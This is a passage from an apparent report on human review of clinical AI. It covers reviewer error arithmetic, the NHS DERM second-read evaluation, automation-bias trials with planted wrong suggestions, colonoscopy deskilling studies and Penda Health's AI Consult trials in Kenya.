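*e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*)

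Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. These figures are illustrative, and measured catch rates depend on the task and the reviewer. The reviewer fixes as many errors as they introduce when the AI's error rate is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 cases as the AI improves.

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review | Error rate after review |
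|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 270 | 670 | 6.70% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 | 4.85% |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 294 | 374 | 3.74% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 297 | 337 | 3.37% |

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewing 10,000 cases prevents only 15 errors overall. If it is wrong in 2%, review nearly doubles the number of errors. A more vigilant reviewer wouldn't solve this, because even one who caught all 200 of the AI's errors would still change 294 right answers to wrong ones. The reviewer would have to be more reluctant to overrule the AI. With a catch rate of 60%, reviewing an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases reduces errors only if the false-correction rate is below about 1.2%.

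The g-AMIE results fit this pattern. The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career physicians' 60 cases and ten of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', but only four of g-AMIE's, where the drafts were better to begin with. The fit is loose because the graders rated the quality of a list of diagnoses instead of marking each one right or wrong.

The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but they probably change as the AI improves. The errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who hasn't seen an error for a week may look less carefully. Either change would lower the catch rate and make review less useful than the table shows. A reviewer who has learned to trust a good system may also change fewer of its right answers, which would make review less harmful.

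### When some errors do more harm than others

Counting errors treats a missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test as equally bad. Let *H* be the average harm from an AI error that the reviewer would catch, and *h* the average harm from a false correction. Review then lowers total harm if *edH* > (1 − *e*)*fh*.

For the AI with a 2% error rate, the reviewer corrects 120 errors and introduces 294. Leaving aside its cost, review is therefore worthwhile if the average error caught is more than 2.45 times as harmful as the average false correction. If it is ten times as harmful, total harm falls from 2,000 units to 1,094, even though the number of errors rises from 200 to 374.

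Weighting errors by harm can also weaken the case for review, because review can reduce the number of errors while increasing the total harm. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer corrects 300 errors and introduces 285. If the false corrections are 20% more harmful on average, perhaps because some of them cancel urgent referrals that patients needed, they do as much harm as 342 ordinary errors, which is more than the harm prevented by correcting 300.

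### What a second read added to DERM

In the UK, staff photograph suspicious moles and other skin lesions through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM (Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy) suggests a diagnosis. If DERM suspects cancer or a precancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice to keep watching the lesion.

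National Health Service (NHS) hospitals began piloting DERM in 2020, and the early sites had a dermatologist check its findings in every case. This "second read" matters most for lesions that DERM classifies as benign, because a dermatologist sees the others anyway. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, from NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research collaboration in south-east England, covers 9,649 patients at four sites.

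The second readers overturned 754 (36%) of the discharges that DERM would have made. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients. The second read found seven cancers among the 754 cases, mostly basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. That is roughly one cancer for every 300 would-be discharges that a dermatologist read.

If only the 307 later discharges count as unnecessary reviews, the second read sent about 44 people for an unnecessary further review for each cancer it found. The other 440 or so patients without a cancer diagnosis are harder to classify, since some may have needed treatment for something else. Catching a missed melanoma could easily justify 44 extra reviews, but the case is much weaker for a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma, especially if the patient would come back when it grew.

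Dermatologists' time was the main cost. NIHR ARC KSS estimates that DERM returned £1.70 for every £1 spent in hospital services, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In primary care, where the evaluation had far fewer patients, the return would fall from £1.10 to £1.00 without it. These estimates may undervalue the second read, because the evaluators had little data on the effects of missed cancers. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping the second read would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 for every 10,000 urgent referrals. Skin Analytics makes DERM and benefits if hospitals use it without a second read.

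Patients and staff found the second read reassuring, and some staff opposed removing it. But dermatologists were scarce, with 24% of consultant posts vacant in 2021, and evidence for DERM was growing. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) reports that when dermatologists ruled out melanoma after examining patients in person, 98.9% of the lesions were free of it, compared with 99.8% when DERM ruled it out. That is about 11 missed melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions for dermatologists and two for DERM.

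High figures like this are easy to reach when a disease is rare. If 2% of lesions were melanomas, a tool that cleared every lesion would still be right 98% of the time. NHS England made the comparison between DERM and dermatologists fairer by using a similar prevalence for both, but the dermatologists' figure came from published studies of other patients.

In February 2024 NHS England set out which device certifications a tool needs to make diagnoses autonomously, and DERM had one of them. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, called for more research in its draft guidance. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), recommended DERM conditionally for three years while researchers collect more evidence. NICE's committee pointed to staff shortages and rising urgent referrals, which delay care for all skin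 conditions.

NHS England's current advice, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, is that a new site should consider starting with a second read, and can move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". Patients should give informed consent before DERM analyses their photographs. For those with black or brown skin, the second read should continue for the full three years. According to Skin Analytics, this longer second read typically affects 2–4% of patients. DERM has performed similarly in these patients so far, but skin cancer is rarer among them, so there are fewer cases to judge by.

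"Local confidence" is a vague condition for removing a safeguard. A few months of second reads could make a site confident that its staff take good photographs and exclude the right patients. But the site would learn little about missed melanomas in that time, because at a rate of two per 1,000 cleared lesions, a site that clears 500 would expect to miss only one.

### Minutes per case

Total approval time is the number of cases multiplied by the time spent reviewing each one. If a hospital's AI produces 400 outputs a day and a careful review of each takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 20 hours. The hospital would need four doctors if each can review for five hours a day before tiring.

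Reviewers spend more time per error caught as the AI improves. If the AI errs in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, they catch 12 errors in every 1,000 cases. At three minutes a case, that takes 50 hours, or about four hours per error caught. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, each catch takes nearly 17 hours. Catching some drug errors would justify that time, but the same doctors could use it to see patients.

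A manager might respond by halving the review time to 90 seconds. If the catch rate then fell from 60% to 30%, reviewers would still spend about four hours per error caught, given the 2% error rate. The hospital would save money but catch half as many errors, and the reviewers might change as many right answers to wrong ones as before, or more.

Approval saves time overall only if it takes less time than the doctor would need without the AI. If a text consultation takes 20 minutes and a g-AMIE review takes 40% less, the review takes 12 minutes, and a physician can handle five patients an hour instead of three. Live supervision of AMIE did not save time in this way, because one doctor watched the chat and another held the usual appointment.

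Outputs also wait while reviewers are busy. If 110 cases arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 100, then after 20 working days 200 patients are waiting and a new case waits two days for a doctor. That may be acceptable for a stable rash, but not for a patient whose draft plan is to start antibiotics today. The error formula leaves out this delay, which affects patients even when the AI and the reviewer are right.

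## How often clinicians catch wrong recommendations

A hospital can rarely measure its reviewers' catch rate or false-correction rate during ordinary work, because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Researchers get around this by showing clinicians deliberately wrong recommendations.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

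| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a catch rate. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Each of the three groups also chose a wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms with a right suggestion. With these rates, the error formula for prior approval gives an error rate of 38% after review by the inexperienced radiologists and 29% after review by the very experienced ones, compared with 30% if nobody had reviewed the suggestions.

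Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones but did not include unaided reading. An eye-tracking study described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, did include it. Ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers spent less time looking at the cancers when the AI had not marked them. The absence of an alert can therefore mislead a radiologist, as a false alert can.

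Experience protects readers from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with radiology residents in which wrong estimates from an LLM reduced the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%. Early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy fell most. A hospital that buys AI so that junior staff can take over some of the reading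 may be choosing the reviewers most likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

### Physicians and a chatbot's wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know who was in which group, graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

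Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because physicians in the group given flawed advice still received sound advice on three of their six cases. If they did as well as the others on those three, they would have averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so scores probably fell further among those who read the wrong advice.

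### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers who plant errors at random can establish that wrong advice caused the drop in scores and know exactly which outputs a careful reviewer should have changed, neither of which is possible with ordinary hospital records.

But catch rates from such experiments may not apply to hospitals. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and in half of the cases for the group in Pakistan that received flawed suggestions, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Clinicians who see that many errors may become suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share in practice, where errors are rare. But they may also check more carefully when a real patient could be harmed. Test sets can also contain far more disease than a clinic sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand,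 2024) studied how radiologists read a set in which half of the mammograms showed cancer, whereas radiologists in a large Swedish screening trial found cancer in about five or six women per 1,000.

Written cases, or vignettes, leave out much of what helps a doctor notice a mistake. A doctor in a clinic can ask another question, examine the patient again, order a test or see whether the treatment works. Vignettes also leave out interruptions and time pressure, which make mistakes harder to notice.

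Planted errors may also differ from the errors a model makes by itself, which could occur in the same cases that doctors find hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied a model's own errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The software showed the doctor these suggestions in some consultations and only recorded them in the others.

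When the AI assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Much of the agreement came from doctors making the same mistake on their own, so an audit that counts every accepted error as automation bias would exaggerate the bias, although the patient is no better off when the doctor makes the mistake independently.

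### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Accepting a recommendation saves effort, and clinicians have many reasons to want that. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration of a later trial, lists time pressure, fatigue, financial incentives that favour speed, and a sense that responsibility is shared with the machine. Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, more than many doctors get with a patient.

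Some outputs are also much harder to check than others. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning needed to make one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more often as its output becomes harder to check.

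A junior colleague who is guessing may hesitate, which warns the senior doctor to look more closely, but an LLM's prose often gives no such warning. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent wording increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. People also defer to advice from other people. In one experiment he describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

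Some clinicians become more confident in their readings without looking at the images again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Residents who changed the BI-RADS category gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, while those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

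Deferring to an AI can be sensible when its errors are rare. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 2% of cases, a clinician working alone is wrong in 15%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 16.4% of cases, and the AI will be right in about nine out of ten of those. A clinician who always defers will be wrong in 2% of cases instead of 15%, but will catch none of the AI's errors. To catch errors without overriding correct answers, the clinician needs some way to tell which disagreements are worth investigating.

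### Warning clinicians about doubtful outputs

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning designed to help physicians catch wrong recommendations in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

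Three LLMs from different companies, including GPT-5.1 itself, rated each recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour of the light. Under the registered plan, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because an average accuracy figure is the same for every case and doctors can't use it to decide which cases to doubt.

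The traffic light may work less well on a model's own errors than on errors inserted by researchers. When researchers insert an error, GPT-5.1 has to rate an answer that it would probably not have given. It may rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two models may share them because they learned from similar material. A green light on a wrong answer could then make the doctor less careful than no light at all. Unnecessary red lights take up time and may lead doctors to reject good advice. A hospital would need to test the lights on errors the model had made itself.

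### When explanations help and when they mislead

Makers of clinical AI often add explanations so that doctors can spot faulty reasoning, but the format of the explanations matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

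| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | +12.2 points | 30% |

Although doctors learn to consider alternatives, Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses looks complete to radiologists, so they choose from it and stop thinking about what it leaves out. Step-by-step reasoning gives them a series of claims they can check for mistakes.

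The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than it appears in the table. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with seven when it gave a list. The figures for following wrong advice are therefore based on a few cases, and not entirely the same cases for each format. The step-by-step group may also have done better because GPT-4 gave it more correct answers. That group still did best after adjustment for whether the advice was right. But in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the list group 95.8%.

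Explanations can increase acceptance of wrong advice because doctors may treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the answer is right. A convincing explanation is good evidence only if wrong answers tend to have less convincing ones. Suppose an LLM is right in 90% of cases and gives convincing explanations for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a doctor's confidence only from 90% to 90.5%. A doctor whose confidence rises to 99% will stop checking too soon. Spitzer and colleagues found that whether an explanation was correct had little effect on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis.

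The explanation may also misrepresent how the software reached its answer. Image software often produces a heat map of the areas that supposedly mattered most. Sánchez points out that such explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output. A heat map centred on a tumour may reassure a radiologist even if the software relied on something else.

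An explanation is more useful if the clinician can quickly check part of it, such as a blood result in the patient's record, a spot on the scan or a passage in a guideline. Asking clinicians which explanation format they prefer may not reveal which one works, since the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment rated the formats as about equally helpful.

### Training, workload limits and test cases

The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of that advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 participants, also recruited only physicians with AI training. A trial that randomly assigned the training would better show whether it helps. Teachers are already trying out courses, including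 *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot that combined a lecture with a chatbot exercise for second-year medical students.

None of these trials compared reviewers with light and heavy workloads, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would catch if their workload were limited. A hospital could measure this by mixing test cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and comparing the share they catch at the beginning and end of a shift.

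A hospital that planted errors to measure how often reviewers catch them would need many test cases. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 120 caught out of 200, the range would narrow to about 53–67%. The hospital would also need test cases with correct recommendations, to find out how often reviewers wrongly change them, and a reliable way to remove every test case before it affected a patient.

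Test cases could also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the hospital plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see about five times as many errors. They might then catch more real errors, or they might become too suspicious and reject more correct recommendations. Sánchez proposes two related checks, tracking how often clinicians override the AI and assessing their skills without it, but says both still need testing.

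### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

Clinicians who rely on AI for years may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

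Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of the 648 they performed without AI (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

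The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used the software, so other changes between the periods may explain the result. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, and that it is unclear why some patients were examined without AI after the software arrived. The patients in the two periods also differed, but at least one difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it, because the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas.

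The results with AI switched on are harder to explain by a simple loss of skill. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% with AI, which is also below the 28.4% the doctors achieved before they had the software. Either the software did not make up for the lost skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 afterwards.

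*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, argues that doctors using AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. It argues that this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. It recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

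A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years, with the software in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% improved even when working without the software, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the software.

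*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The software may have drawn doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. But the researchers did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

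In the largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) supplied detection software to randomly selected hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. This suggests that any loss of skill was too small to cancel the benefit while doctors had the software, but it does not show how well they would do if the software failed. Calafiore also describes an editorial warning that trainees could rely on the software and never learn to find growths themselves, and that nobody would notice until someone switched it off.

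### When the AI alone scores higher

An LLM working alone can outscore physicians who have access to it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

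The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation. In the later results from Pakistan, even physicians who could consult error-free recommendations chose the wrong first diagnosis in nearly one case in ten, which suggests that underuse of correct recommendations was part of the problem there.

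Goh's comparison also favoured GPT-4 in some ways. Someone had already questioned and examined the patients and recorded the relevant findings. The graders gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM can easily do at length. The result for GPT-4 alone came from three runs on the same six cases, and its lead over physicians working without it had a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

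The problem persists in later studies. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment. Physicians reviewing the more recent g-AMIE's list of diagnoses made it worse more often than they improved it. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* describes an LLM that scored higher than physicians on a range of diagnostic and planning tasks, but this does not show how well physicians would do with its help.

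Doctors can still do better with an LLM than without one. In the Spanish simulation, they included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. Doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up, which probably made the gain look larger than it would be in a clinic. At least one author was affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

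The evidence that AI helps clinicians is strongest for tasks where they can easily check its output. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helped there because a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked area, while an LLM's diagnosis takes much more work to verify. If he is right, a more accurate LLM will not necessarily make its reviewers more useful, because they will still struggle to tell which answers to reject.

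## Letting the clinician decide first and the AI check

A clinician who has already reached a diagnosis can compare the AI's answer with it. One way to use this is to reverse the usual order, so that the clinician commits to a judgement first and the software then either flags a problem with it or shows nothing.

Having the clinician decide first should protect independent judgement, because people who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. It also limits the harm the software can do, because if the software misses a mistake or the clinician ignores its alert, the patient usually gets the same care as without AI.

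Suppose clinicians make mistakes in 100 of 1,000 visits. The software flags 80 of those mistakes and raises false alarms in 90 of the other 900 visits. If clinicians correct themselves after half of the true alerts, they fix 40 mistakes. If they also change a correct decision to a wrong one after a tenth of the false alarms, they make nine new mistakes, which leaves 69 mistakes in all.

The clinician still has to do all the work of an unaided visit and then deal with the alerts, so this arrangement is unlikely to save time. It also starts from the clinician's error rate instead of the AI's. If the AI alone would have been wrong in only 20 of those visits, 69 mistakes is a poor result.

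### Comparing the two orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could see the AI's analysis from the start. The other group first wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. In both groups, the AI could compare the physician's analysis with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

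Physicians who consulted the AI first averaged 85%, and those who assessed the case themselves first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who assessed the case first had scored 75% before consulting the AI, and the AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

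These results favour showing the AI's answer first, but only for cases like these, where GPT-4 was usually right and physicians who stayed close to its answer did well. Having physicians decide first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the researchers did not plant errors to test that. Second opinions also did some harm, lowering the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 of 146 cases, though they raised it in 52.

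GPT-4 was also less independent when it went second. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both together. In a sample of 58 cases, it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. A physician may mistake a partly copied answer for independent confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the model diagnose the case before it receives the physician's answer. Software that checks a treatment plan is harder to keep independent because it has to see the plan.

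### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In the first version of Penda's AI Consult software, clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the LLM GPT-4o. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Some clinicians skipped the software when they felt confident, so it could not catch their mistakes in cases they thought were easy.

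The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. When the clinician finishes typing the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- **Green** appears as a tick and means that the model has no concerns.
- **Yellow** appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
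- **Red** opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though he or she can still leave the decision unchanged.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

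*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of alerts right. It first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. Penda also relaxed the rule for incomplete medical histories, which was triggering too many red alerts, but missing vital signs still triggered one. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

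Checking in stages makes the clinician's judgement less independent than a single check at the end would. An alert about the patient's history arrives before the clinician has chosen a diagnosis, and can influence that choice.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used the software. After an initial month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it. They avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

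Installing the software was not enough. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, or the "left in red" rate. The software also ran invisibly for clinicians who did not have access, so Penda could measure the rate in both groups. It began at 35–40% in each. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians who used AI Consult, and showed each clinician in that group how their rate compared with their peers'. The group's rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%.

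Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool may have become better at treating patients, or at writing notes that GPT-4o was less likely to mark red.

The main results have the same weakness because the physicians rated notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write longer ones. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on which notes contained errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Visits with the software took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it.

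A green result from the AI was weak evidence that the clinician's diagnosis was right. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where the AI's last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 35% where it was yellow and 46% where it was red.

### No clear benefit for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 *Nature Medicine* trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether AI Consult also helped patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death.

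Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because the researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A panel of Kenyan family physicians did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI Consult group more highly.

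Better decisions may also have little effect on these outcomes. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own. Patients' behaviour can be a poor guide to the quality of their care. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

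The software cost about four US cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits seen in the earlier study did not recur.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against AI Consult, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours it. This can happen when the two groups attend different clinics. In this invented example, patients do better with AI at both clinics but worse overall:

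| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 in 400 (1.0%) | 15 in 1,000 (1.5%) |
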